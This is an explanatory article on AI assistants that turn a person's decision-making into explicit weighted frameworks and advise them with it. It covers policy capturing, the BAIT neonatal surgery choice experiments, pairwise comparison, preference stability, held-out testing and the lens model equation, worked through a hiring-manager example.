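# AI That Codifies a Person's Reasoning and Applies It Back to Them

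## What it means for an AI to apply your own reasoning to you

An AI assistant can write down how a person makes decisions and then use what it wrote to advise that person. It first learns the person's reasoning, by asking questions or studying past decisions, and writes it out as a framework of explicit criteria, weights and rules. It then applies the framework to a new case and gives the person the result as advice, a reminder or a correction.

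Suppose a hiring manager has filled many similar posts. She tells an assistant what she looks for and shows it the applications she has already scored. The assistant drafts a scoring guide, and she approves it. She is about to make an offer to the next applicant when the assistant reports that, by her guide, this person scores 64 out of 100, below the 70 at which she hires. In principle, this advice applies only her own standards, which gives it an unusual kind of authority. To reject it, she has to disagree with those standards or with the assistant's account of them.

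The idea is older than current chatbots. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a moral AI advisor that the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2018. The advisor would start from a person's stated values and work out what those values imply, using far more information than the person could handle alone.

### What sets it apart from similar systems

A recommender system, such as one that fills a video feed, also learns from a person's past choices. It predicts what the person will click and shows them more of it. The person usually sees no criteria and gets no verdict to dispute. The two also differ in what counts as success. A prediction that the manager will again pass over someone with a career gap may be correct even if she wishes she would do otherwise. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) warns that a personal assistant that treats predicted behavior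 as a goal the user endorses could reinforce habits the user wants to change.

Written rules about a user are not necessarily a framework in the sense used here. In *DRACULA* (2026), a language model writes five rules describing a user's preferences, based on which actions the user did and did not select for a research assistant and the user's reasons. Anyone can read the rules, but they are used to predict the user's next selections. They would serve as a framework only if an assistant used them to tell the user something about a decision.

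Other advisors have values built in from the start. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) calls these generic advisors and imagines versions that promote utilitarianism or Calvinism; a Catholic chatbot that gives advice on faith already exists. A generic advisor keeps giving the same answer, whatever the user has learned in the meantime. Lang prefers personalized advisors, which work from the user's own values, including the user's idea of the person they want to become (the aspirational self). For the hiring manager, a scoring guide from head office would be a generic advisor even if it matched her own.

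Some models stand in for a person who cannot decide. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores an agent for advance care planning, in which people settle their medical wishes ahead of time. The agent takes a person's lifestyle, goals of care and views on trading pain or cost against a longer life, and predicts whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a given scenario. While the person is well, they can read the prediction and correct it, so all four steps are present. If doctors relied on the same model after the person lost consciousness, the prediction would go to the doctors and the family, and the only person entitled to correct it would be unable to do so.

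### Decision support built from experts' own choices

Some decision support for doctors comes close to the definition. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021), short for Behavioral Artificial Intelligence Technology, describes a system that infers weights from specialists' choices about hypothetical patients and presents the results back to those specialists. Its example is the choice between operating on a premature baby with necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease, and giving comfort care. The system estimates the chance that a specialist picked at random from the group would recommend surgery for a particular baby, such as 18%, and uses colors to mark which facts about the baby raised or lowered the figure. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a version built for intensive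 care doctors deciding whether to continue life support. In its sample case, only 9% of colleagues would have continued.

Both systems stretch the definition because the framework comes from a group rather than one person. A doctor who consults it sees the average judgment of a group that includes her, so she can disagree with it without contradicting herself. Ten Broeke and colleagues also distinguish the model's percentage, which describes what the pool of experts "would" do, from guidelines and protocols, which prescribe what a doctor "should" do.

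That line can shift depending on how the system is used. In *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, Diemel quotes Caspar Chorus, a co-founder of the company that sells the method, on a power station where the system might act automatically if at least nine in ten experts would agree that a valve needs replacing. The system would then act without returning a verdict to anyone, which removes the fourth step.

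### Assistants that keep a user's instructions, memories and rules

Most people will encounter the practice in a general chatbot, which now keeps several kinds of records about its user. The simplest is custom instructions, which the user writes once and the assistant applies to every new conversation. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests including one's role, a preferred tone, and guardrails such as "Ask clarifying questions if requirements are unclear".

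According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as separate topics during the conversation, without the user having to write them. The user can open any topic to read, change or delete it. By default, Claude leaves out health, religious belief, politics and similar matters.

ChatGPT's newer memory uses a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming to build a picture of the user from many past chats and revise it over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists three forms a preference can take: an instruction about how to respond, a personal constraint such as being vegetarian, and an implicit preference, such as wanting local suggestions because the user lives near San Francisco. For subscribers who opt in, Google's Gemini can personalize answers from connected services as well as past chats and the user's instructions. Google lists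 these services as Workspace (including Gmail), Photos, Search and YouTube.

Products differ in how much of this a user can inspect. Anthropic says the list of topics shows everything Claude remembers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. In both products, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. If the manager once remarked that gaps in a CV worry her, and later deleted that chat, the remark could still be saved.

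Skills come closest to a framework. A skill is a folder of instructions that the assistant loads when a task matches its description, and Anthropic's *Teach Claude your way of working using skills* lists "your analysis framework" among the things worth including. The user can write a skill by hand or record one in the Mac app. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user records one by performing the task on screen for up to about ten minutes while talking it through, and Claude drafts a skill that the user can save or dismiss. Anthropic advises narrating because the screen alone won't show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. Recording a skill is thus elicitation and writing-down in a consumer product. If the manager recorded herself going through a few applications, Claude could load the resulting skill at the next one and give her a score,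 which would complete the four steps. Unlike the doctors' system, though, the skill would be based on Claude's understanding of what she said and did in the recording, with no statistical fitting of weights to her past decisions.

Much of what assistants store, such as a preference for short answers, looks irrelevant to decisions but can still affect whether the user or the assistant makes them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios in which a user faced a choice. With neutral memory, at most 3% of answers told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. With a stored preference for brevity, the share ranged from 3% to 38%. In such cases, the user sees a confident recommendation with no sign that an old remark about length produced it.

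Some of the criteria may also not be the person's own, because people leave a lot unsaid and an assistant that has to produce a complete guide will fill the gaps. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes that an agent show its criteria before it starts work, let the user revise them, and mark beside each later judgment whether the user selected the criterion or the agent proposed it. Without a label like this, the manager can't tell which parts of the guide came from her.

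### Noise and bias in the manager's scores

The manager scores applicants out of 100 and hires at 70 or above. She considers a work sample, an interview, references, and whether the applicant's career is unbroken. Each is a cue, a piece of information about the case that her judgment can draw on. The weight of a cue is how much it counts. If one step up on the work sample moves her total twice as far as one step up on the references, the work sample has twice the weight.

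Her scores have two kinds of error. If she scored the same application on different days under different names, her totals would vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two thirds of them would fall within 8 points of her average for that application. This variation is noise, and it is as likely to raise an applicant's score as to lower it. She also scores people with career breaks 6 points too low on average. An error that leans one way on average is bias, and averaging repeated scores of the same person would not remove it.

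Suppose every applicant has a deserved score, the one that best reflects how well they would do the job, and that her average score matches it except for the career-break penalty. If her scores follow a bell curve, noise alone will push an applicant who deserves 72 below 70 about 40% of the time. If the same applicant has a career break, her average score for them falls to 66, and the chance of rejection rises to about 69%.

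The two errors combine by a simple rule: the mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. For applicants with career breaks that is

$$6^2 + 8^2 = 100,$$

so her typical miss is 10 points. Remove the noise and leave the bias, and it drops to 6. Remove the bias and leave the noise, and it drops only to 8. On this measure noise is the larger of her two problems, even for the people she is biased against.

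Noise is also much easier to find than bias. She only needs to score some old applications a second time, without knowing she has seen them before, and compare the scores. To detect the bias, she needs evidence from outside her scores, such as how people with career breaks perform once hired, and she has little of it because she rejects so many of them.

### Accuracy, coherence and fidelity

Whether an assistant would sharpen her judgment depends on what "sharper" means, and it could mean at least three things. Accuracy is how well her scores predict who will do the job well. Coherence is how consistently she gives equivalent applications equivalent scores. Fidelity is how closely her decisions match what she values, which her past decisions may not reflect.

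Suppose the assistant studies her old scores and reproduces her average way of scoring, including the penalty. It is perfectly coherent, because it gives the same application the same score every time. Its accuracy is mixed. Her typical error shrinks, as calculated above, but the applicant who deserves 72 and has a career break now always scores 66. That applicant used to have about a 31% chance of a lucky day and now has none. If the scorer believes, as many people would if asked, that nobody should lose a job for having raised a child or recovered from an illness, the framework also fails on fidelity, because it reproduces how she scored and not what she values.

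People's actions are a poor guide to their values, even when no bias is involved. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, is designed around the point that one action can reflect several different values. Some of its advisors recommend the option that a participant's measured values favor but argue for it from the competing value. A framework can likewise reach the right decision for the wrong reason. Two managers may turn down the same applicant, one because she values reliability and the other because she values teamwork. A framework that confuses the two values will seem right until an applicant has one quality but lacks the other.

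Reports of a system's "accuracy" therefore need careful reading. In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) ran the system for premature babies on 40 past patients and reported an accuracy of 85% for a model built from specialists at the same hospital and 80% for a nationwide one. Those figures measure agreement with what the doctors had decided, not with how the babies fared or would have fared. They are probably too high as well, since the researchers set the cutoff between "operate" and "don't" using the same 40 patients. The study could hardly have measured accuracy against outcomes, because half of the babies received comfort care and died, and no one can find out how surgery would have gone for them. For decisions like this one, that measurement may be impossible, which would leave only the other two standards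 for judging the system.

Hiring does have outcomes to predict, and predicting them well can conflict with the manager's values. Suppose the firm's records show that people who live near the office stay longer. An assistant that added home address as a cue would predict better, but it would be less faithful to the manager's reasoning if she thought hiring on that basis was indefensible. Or she may want references to count heavily because she thinks people who treated their former colleagues well deserve a chance. If references are poor predictors of performance, an assistant that does what she asked will pick slightly weaker staff.

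Companies that make assistants mostly test something close to fidelity to a person's stated preferences. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current. If those were the only measures, an assistant that stored the manager's remark about gaps in a CV and marked down every applicant who had one would pass.

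## How a person's reasoning is turned into a framework

An assistant can build a framework from a person's decisions, using choice experiments or regression on past judgments. It can also build one from what the person says about deciding, using interviews or pairwise comparisons. These methods can produce quite different weights for the same person, so it matters what information each one uses.

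### Regression on past judgments

Psychologists call this method policy capturing, because it tries to capture the "policy" by which someone combines information. Suppose the hiring manager has kept 60 old applications with her scores. The assistant turns each one into a row of numbers: marks from 0 to 10 for the work sample (W), the interview (I) and the references (R), a 1 or a 0 for whether there is a career break (B), and the total she gave. It then searches for the weights that come closest to reproducing her totals, which in practice means making the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. The output might be

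$$\text{score} = 5 + 4W + 3I + 2R - 6B.$$

Such a formula models the judge by predicting how she would rate applications she hasn't seen. An applicant with 7 for the work sample, 7 for the interview, 8 for references and a career break gets a predicted rating of 64. Without the break, the same applicant would be rated 70 and get the job. The penalty can appear even if the manager never mentions career breaks, but someone has to record them, because a regression can't weight a cue that isn't in its data.

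Old files make it hard to estimate how much weight she gives each cue. If people with strong work samples also tend to interview well, many ways of splitting the weight between those two cues will reproduce her totals about equally well. Rare cues are even harder to estimate. Her scores vary by 8 points from noise alone, so if only 4 of the 60 applicants had a career break, the estimated penalty for one has a standard error of about 4 points. A true penalty of 6 points could plausibly be estimated as anything from a 14-point penalty to a small bonus.

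### Choice experiments and BAIT

A choice experiment avoids both problems by inventing the cases. The designer varies the cues independently and picks the combinations whose answers are most informative about the weights. Caspar Chorus, whose company sells the method, told Diemel that millions of hypothetical patients are possible but 20 or 30 well-chosen ones are enough.

BAIT, the Dutch system for premature babies with severe bowel disease, works this way. In the pilot by ten Broeke and colleagues, two neonatologists and two pediatric surgeons first defined the decision and named 14 factors that presumably influence it. They set levels for each factor, such as a poor, intermediate or good prognosis from a brain ultrasound. The designers ruled out combinations of levels that don't occur in real life and used the rest to create 35 hypothetical babies. Fifteen specialists then recommended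 surgery or comfort care for each baby, which gave 525 answers.

For the national version, van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, invited 109 specialists from all the Dutch neonatal centers. Of these, 62 took part: 45 neonatologists, 16 pediatric surgeons and a physician assistant. They gave 2,170 answers, 59% of them in favor of surgery. Because each answer is a yes or a no, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

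$$P(\text{surgery}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{14} x_{14})}}$$

Each $x$ is the level of one factor and each $\beta$ is its weight. The software adjusts the weights until the answers that the specialists actually gave are as probable as possible under the formula. Raising $e$ to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of recommending surgery multiply when that factor improves by one level. These were the six most important factors:

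| Factor | Weight per level | Odds ratio | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis from brain ultrasound | 1.40 | 4.06 | 20% |
| Birth weight | 0.58 | 1.78 | 13% |
| Hemodynamics (stability of the circulation) | 0.76 | 2.15 | 11% |
| Gestational age | 0.45 | 1.56 | 10% |
| Congenital comorbidity (other conditions present from birth) | 0.69 | 1.99 | 10% |
| Parents' preference | 0.65 | 1.91 | 9% |

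If half the specialists would recommend surgery for a baby, an ultrasound prognosis one level better would raise the predicted share to 80%. If instead the parents leaned one level further toward surgery, the share would rise from 50% to 66%. The baby's sex, its growth since birth and the parents' estimated capacity to care for it had no statistically significant effect. Surgeons recommended surgery somewhat more often than neonatologists (62% against 57%), and the two groups' weights clearly differed only for circulation, which surgeons weighted more heavily.

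The last column of the table shows each factor's relative importance, which is its weight multiplied by the number of steps between its lowest and highest level, as a share of the total for all factors. Birth weight ranks above circulation because the designers gave it four levels and circulation only three. If they had left out the top level, 1,500 grams, and the weight per level had stayed the same, birth weight's share would have dropped from 13% to about 9%. A ranking of what matters most to a person therefore depends partly on the questionnaire's design.

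The researchers also treated every step between neighboring levels as equal in the national model, to make it easier to read. The pilot had estimated some steps separately, and they were very unequal. Going from 24 to 26 weeks of gestation added 1.66 to the weighted sum, while going from 26 to 28 added only 0.20. Thoral and colleagues also used equal steps in their intensive care version, although they had found uneven steps for age, life expectancy and two other criteria.

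For each scenario, the national model predicted the share of specialists who would recommend surgery, and its predictions were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points. That is a close fit, but van Varsseveld and colleagues measured it in the same experiment they had used to estimate the weights, and it applies to the specialists as a group. Thirty-five yes-or-no answers are too few to estimate 14 weights for one doctor with any precision, so an assistant estimating the hiring manager's own weights would have to ask her many more questions or use fewer cues.

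### Comparing criteria two at a time

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, gets weights from a person more directly. The person compares two criteria at a time and says how many times more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (overwhelmingly more important). The method then calculates weights that add up to 100% and a number that measures how consistent the answers are.

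Suppose the manager says that the work sample is twice as important as the interview, the interview twice as important as the references, and the work sample four times as important as the references. With the criteria in that order, her answers fill a grid in which each entry is the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 4 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/4 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

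One standard way to get the weights is to multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root (for three criteria), which here gives 2, 1 and 0.5. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. Her answers are perfectly consistent because she rated the first criterion twice as important as the second, the second twice as important as the third, and the first four times as important as the third.

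Now suppose that she gives the same first two answers but then says that the references are twice as important as the work sample. This makes her answers circular. The numbers in every row multiply to 1, so each criterion gets a weight of 33%. An assistant that showed only the weights would tell her that she values all three criteria equally, even though she rated one criterion above another in each of her three answers.

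The consistency ratio exists to catch this. It uses the grid's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which equals the number of criteria $n$ when the answers agree perfectly and is larger when they don't:

$$CR = \frac{(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n-1)}{RI_n}$$

$RI_n$ is the average value of the numerator for grids filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. For the manager's circle, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.5, so the ratio is 0.25/0.58, or 0.43. The usual limit is 0.1. Reversing any one of her three answers would bring the ratio down to about 0.05. But each reversal puts a different criterion on top, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one, so she has to choose.

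Software can also do the repair. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts the criteria and pairwise comparisons from a user's stated goal, such as choosing a printer for a remote team. The drafts often contradicted themselves. Of 117 grids the model wrote for 20 decisions, only 57.3% met the limit. A repair program that looked for nearby values on Saaty's scale brought all 117 under it. Automatic repair seems harmless when a language model made the comparisons, but if a person made them, it settles a question that the person has left open. The system also displays which comparisons conflict. One user, a specialist in these methods, found that the conflicts in his hotel framework came mostly from "cancellation flexibility" and fixed them himself in three adjustments.

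A low ratio means only that the answers are consistent with each other. The manager could compare her criteria with perfect consistency and still score applicants in some other way. She is also unlikely to list "no career break" as a criterion if seeing it written down would embarrass her, so the framework would omit her penalty for career breaks. That might make the framework fairer than she is, but it would describe her hiring poorly.

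### Interviews and memory files

A language model can also ask the person about their reasoning, as the assistant did before it drafted the manager's scoring guide. A memory file is instead built from remarks the manager makes in other conversations, and she may never check it. Both methods turn ordinary talk into text, which can include rules that a weighted sum cannot, such as "discount a bad reference if the applicant left after a dispute".

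People can struggle to put numbers on their reasoning. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with people who had chosen which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Many felt that weighting the patients' features best described how they decided, but when asked for the weights, they could say only which features counted for more. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. The reasons they gave for their decisions were more revealing than these general descriptions. An interviewer, human or machine, would probably do better to go through real applications with the manager and ask why she scored each one as she did. If she says only that the work sample matters most and the file gives it a weight of 40%, that figure came from the language model.

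Asking in advance also misses criteria that people recognize only when they see a case. When a head of procurement used CritLens to choose printers, the language model's initial criteria covered 59.1% of the passages in customer reviews. He read some of the rest, noticed complaints about clogged printheads, and added printhead reliability as a criterion, and the second-place printer moved up to first. The model can also propose criteria that no review mentions. In the hotel case, the user deleted four such criteria, including meeting facilities.

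### When stated and inferred weights disagree

Research from the 1970s gives reason to distrust what people say about their own decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave confident but wrong explanations of their behavior. In one, shoppers favored the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A 1971 review of work on policy capturing by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had described a more specific error, in which people overstated the weight they gave to minor cues and understated how much they relied on a few major ones.

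Newer studies find similar gaps. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose between hypothetical kidney patients who differed on eight features, and asked those who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers showed the largest gap between those ratings and the importance inferred from their choices, probably because they used few features but rated several as influential. In the intensive care study, doctors told Thoral and colleagues during the design sessions that a patient's expected length of stay would influence them, but it had no detectable effect on the choices of the 36 doctors who took part. The choices alone can't show whether the doctors were wrong about themselves or the written cases lacked the context that makes length of stay informative.

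*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by relying on what people say they prefer instead of how they behave. It tests simple rules that use four cues to predict when people would want AI help with their writing. A rule based on survey answers gave urgency 40% of the weight, though urgency had no predictive power, and was right 57.7% of the time. Weighting all four cues equally did slightly better, at 58.9%. Weights inferred from behavior, with 55% on the effort involved, reached 61.3%. The loss in accuracy is small, but the survey-based rule is badly wrong as an explanation, because an AI using it would keep telling users that urgency was driving their choices.

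People sometimes describe their own reasoning correctly. In *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making* (2025), participants picked a route after seeing which way others had gone. Of the 149 who said they had followed the majority, 116 (78%) had done so, compared with 115 of the 233 (49%) who reported some other strategy. A single simple rule may be easier to report correctly than the relative weights of a dozen cues.

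Inferred weights can also be hard to estimate reliably for one person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied which features of an AI's answers people reward, such as length. Users differed from each other in stable ways. But when the researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves, the weights estimated from one half barely predicted the weights from the other. In simulations with realistic differences between people, the correlation between halves was at most 0.044. The reasons people reported were far more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76, though a repeatable reason can still be wrong. An assistant that fits weights to a few dozen of one user's choices and presents them as a discovery about that user may be describing mostly random variation.

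### A formula that predicts without describing

Even weights that predict a person's judgments well may not describe how that person thinks. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called the formulas produced by policy capturing "paramorphic" representations of judgment. He took the word from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula can produce the same answers as a person through a different process.

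Suppose the manager actually first rejects anyone who scores below 5 on the work sample, then weighs up the rest. Few applicants combine a bad work sample with an excellent interview and references, so the formula above would match most of her decisions. Then someone applies with 4 for the work sample, 10 for the interview, 10 for references and no career break. The formula gives 71, and the assistant advises her to hire someone she would have rejected. One such miss would hardly matter if she only wanted a prediction, but it matters more when the assistant presents the formula as her own reasoning, because she might believe it. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their system, which can show how much each criterion counts but not why doctors consider it relevant.

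A framework can also describe someone's behavior accurately and still include things the person would disown. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, gives the example of smokers, most of whom want to quit. A system that learned from their purchases would conclude that they want cigarettes. When Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions, the result revealed a gender bias that people had missed when looking at those decisions one by one. Morewedge and colleagues don't think asking people instead would solve this, since people often can't explain their preferences. They suggest comparing what people do with what they say to find where the two differ. The manager's career-break penalty would be one such difference, since it shows up in the regression but probably not in the interview. The assistant can then ask her about it before it becomes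 a rule.

### Preferences that change between sessions

All four methods assume there is something stable to find. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, in which case the question helps shape the answer. Morewedge and colleagues describe how people save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future raises than when they reduce today's income. A system that observed only one of these arrangements would misjudge how much people want to save.

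People sometimes answer the same moral question differently when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, people almost never changed their answers. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18% of the time. Accidental choices don't explain this, because people in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

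Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions, with 60 choices in each, and fitted a separate set of weights to every session. This let them distinguish someone who wavers on hard cases from someone whose weights have changed. About 150 people had steady answers and steady weights, and a similar number were unsteady in both. The most awkward pattern for an assistant seems to be a third one, in which some people with steady answers came to rely more and more on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, which would make the later weights the ones to keep, or they may have been getting tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well. An assistant could do that by showing the manager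 both sets of weights and asking what changed.

### Testing the framework on cases it was not built from

Each method leaves different things out:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on past judgments | Old cases and the person's verdicts | Weights | Cues nobody recorded, cutoff rules, rare cues |
| Choice experiment | Answers to designed cases | Weights and a predicted probability | Cues outside the design, pressures of a real decision |
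| Pairwise comparison | Statements of relative importance | Weights and a consistency ratio | Habits the person doesn't notice or won't admit |
| Interview or memory file | Ordinary talk | Written criteria, rules and exceptions | Reliable numbers, unnoticed habits |

Whichever method the assistant uses, it can check the framework on held-out cases, meaning decisions it did not use to build the framework. With the manager's 60 applications, it could build the framework from 40 and use it to predict her scores on the other 20.

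The manager's own inconsistency limits how accurate any framework can be. Even a perfect copy of her average way of scoring would typically miss by 8 points. If the framework misses by 12, the framework itself contributes about 9 points of error, because errors combine by their squares and 12² is roughly 8² + 9². It is also useful to compare the framework with one that uses equal weights. If it can't beat equal weights, as the survey-based rule for writing help could not, there is no reason to trust its particular weights. The pattern of the misses may also show what is wrong. If the framework overrates nearly everyone with a work sample score below 5, the manager probably has a cutoff.

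For this test, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on 80% of each person's choices and used the rest to measure its errors. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for people who were steady in both. For the unsteady group, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate over later sessions, so one successful test doesn't show that a framework will stay accurate.

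The test of BAIT on past patients by Verhoeven and colleagues shows how much new cases can reveal. The nationwide version predicted majority support for surgery for at least three quarters of the babies who had received comfort care. Its agreement with the doctors depended on counting any predicted support below 89% as advice for comfort care. Part of the reason may be that the hospital's own specialists had recommended surgery less often in the experiment than their colleagues elsewhere (53% against 62%).

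For nine babies, the nationwide version, the hospital's own version, or both wrongly predicted the doctors' decision. In six of those cases, the doctors had done what the parents wanted. Parents' wishes have a relative importance of only about 9% in both versions, and Verhoeven and colleagues concluded that doctors give them more weight in practice than the experiment suggested. In another case, the doctors advised against surgery, against the parents' wishes, for a baby under 500 grams with severe sepsis and a very low platelet count. Both versions had predicted more than 85% support for surgery, but their 14 factors did not include sepsis or platelet count.

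A framework that doesn't match the person's scores on held-out cases doesn't always need fixing. If the manager sees the career-break penalty and removes it, the framework will score applicants with career breaks an average of 6 points higher than she did, which is the change she asked for.

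## Why a model of a person can judge better than the person

The manager's inconsistency limits how closely any framework can copy her scores, but it also means a framework may judge better than she does. An assistant can fit a formula to her past scores alone, without knowing how anyone performed once hired, and the formula may still predict performance more accurately than her scores do. According to *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), the psychologist Robyn Dawes coined the term "bootstrapping" for this because it suggests people lifting themselves by their own bootstraps.

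People apply their own rules inconsistently, and most of that inconsistency is error. A formula that applies the same rules the same way every time avoids this error, so it should be more accurate than the person it came from.

People's judgment is inconsistent, whereas a formula gives the same output for the same input. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons a clinician who sees the same case twice may judge it differently. Armstrong reports that when Robert Libby asked loan officers to judge ten companies a second time, 89% of the answers matched the first ones.

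The claim that the unevenness is mostly error is open to doubt. Suppose the manager gives an applicant 6 points more than her usual weights would. She may have read the application straight after a terrible one, or she may have noticed that the applicant's work sample, though average, tackled a harder problem than the others did. A formula discards both kinds of departure, so it judges better than she does only if her errors outweigh her useful adjustments.

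### The lens model equation

Psychologists measure this with the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The manager can't observe how well an applicant will do the job, so she has to view it through the cues, as if through a lens. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the standard version, which uses two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the manager's scores, as in policy capturing, and the other predicts how people actually performed. The lens model equation then splits her accuracy into parts:

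$$r_a = G \cdot R_e \cdot R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

Every term is a correlation, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

- $r_a$ is her accuracy, the correlation between her scores and actual performance.
- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts performance. It depends on the task and has nothing to do with her.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces her scores. Researchers usually call it consistency, but it also falls if she steadily follows a rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as a cutoff.
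- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It measures how well her weights match the ones that predict performance.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if people tend to do better than their cues suggest when she scores them higher than her formula would.

When her formula does the scoring instead of her, the scores are an exact weighted sum of the cues, so $R_s$ rises to 1. The second half of the equation becomes 0 because $\sqrt{1-1^2}$ is 0, so the model's accuracy is $G \cdot R_e$.

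The same result follows from how regression works. Write actual performance as $Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + e$, where $\hat{Y}_e$ is the best prediction from the cues and $e$ is the remainder. Regression produces a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of cues, including the manager's formula $\hat{Y}_s$. The formula can correlate with performance only through $\hat{Y}_e$:

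$$\text{corr}(\hat{Y}_s, Y_e) = \text{corr}(\hat{Y}_s, \hat{Y}_e)\cdot\frac{\text{sd}(\hat{Y}_e)}{\text{sd}(Y_e)} = G \cdot R_e$$

Suppose that for the manager $G$ is 0.8, $R_e$ is 0.7 and $R_s$ is 0.75. (Her 8 points of noise would produce roughly that $R_s$ if her scores had an overall standard deviation of 12 points.) If her departures from the formula are pure noise, $C$ is 0, so her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42 and the formula's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If scores and performance follow bell curves and two applicants are picked at random, the one she scores higher will be the better performer 64% of the time, and the one the formula scores higher will be the better performer 69% of the time.

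If $C$ is 0.4 instead, because she notices things in interviews that her marks don't record, the second half of the equation adds 0.4 × 0.66 × 0.71, or about 0.19. Her accuracy rises to about 0.61, and she beats her model, which stays at 0.56. The two are level when her outside knowledge adds exactly what her inconsistency takes away:

$$C = \frac{G \cdot R_e\,(1-R_s)}{\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}} = \frac{0.14}{0.47} \approx 0.30$$

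Goldberg used the same comparison to work out when a model should judge better than the person it is based on. If the cues predict the outcome perfectly, the judge can't know anything useful beyond them, so a model of any judge who is inconsistent but has some accuracy will outperform that judge. The gap closes as the judge becomes more consistent, because the person and the model then give nearly the same scores.

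The equation doesn't account for constant errors or for errors in the cue values. Because $r_a$ is a correlation, it would be unchanged if the manager scored everyone 10 points too low, although she would hire far fewer people at a pass mark of 70. The cue values can also be wrong, because she marks the interviews herself. Her formula removes noise from the way she combines her marks, but not from the marks themselves. If she gives a 5 on a bad day to someone who would usually get a 7, that person loses 6 points, because the formula multiplies the interview mark by 3.

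### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on the task of telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test that gives each patient a profile of 11 scores. Many clinicians thought this task unsuited to formulas because they believed the two groups differed in patterns among the scores, which a simple weighted sum would miss. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings.

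The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) did better than the clinician they were based on. The differences were small, with the models' correlations ranging from 0.01 lower to 0.07 higher than the clinicians'.

The terms of the equation show where the typical gain came from. $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the typical clinician's accuracy by about 0.07, and whatever the clinician saw beyond the weighted sum raised it by about 0.05. The clinicians were apparently right that the patterns contained something useful, but it didn't help them enough to make up for their inconsistent ratings.

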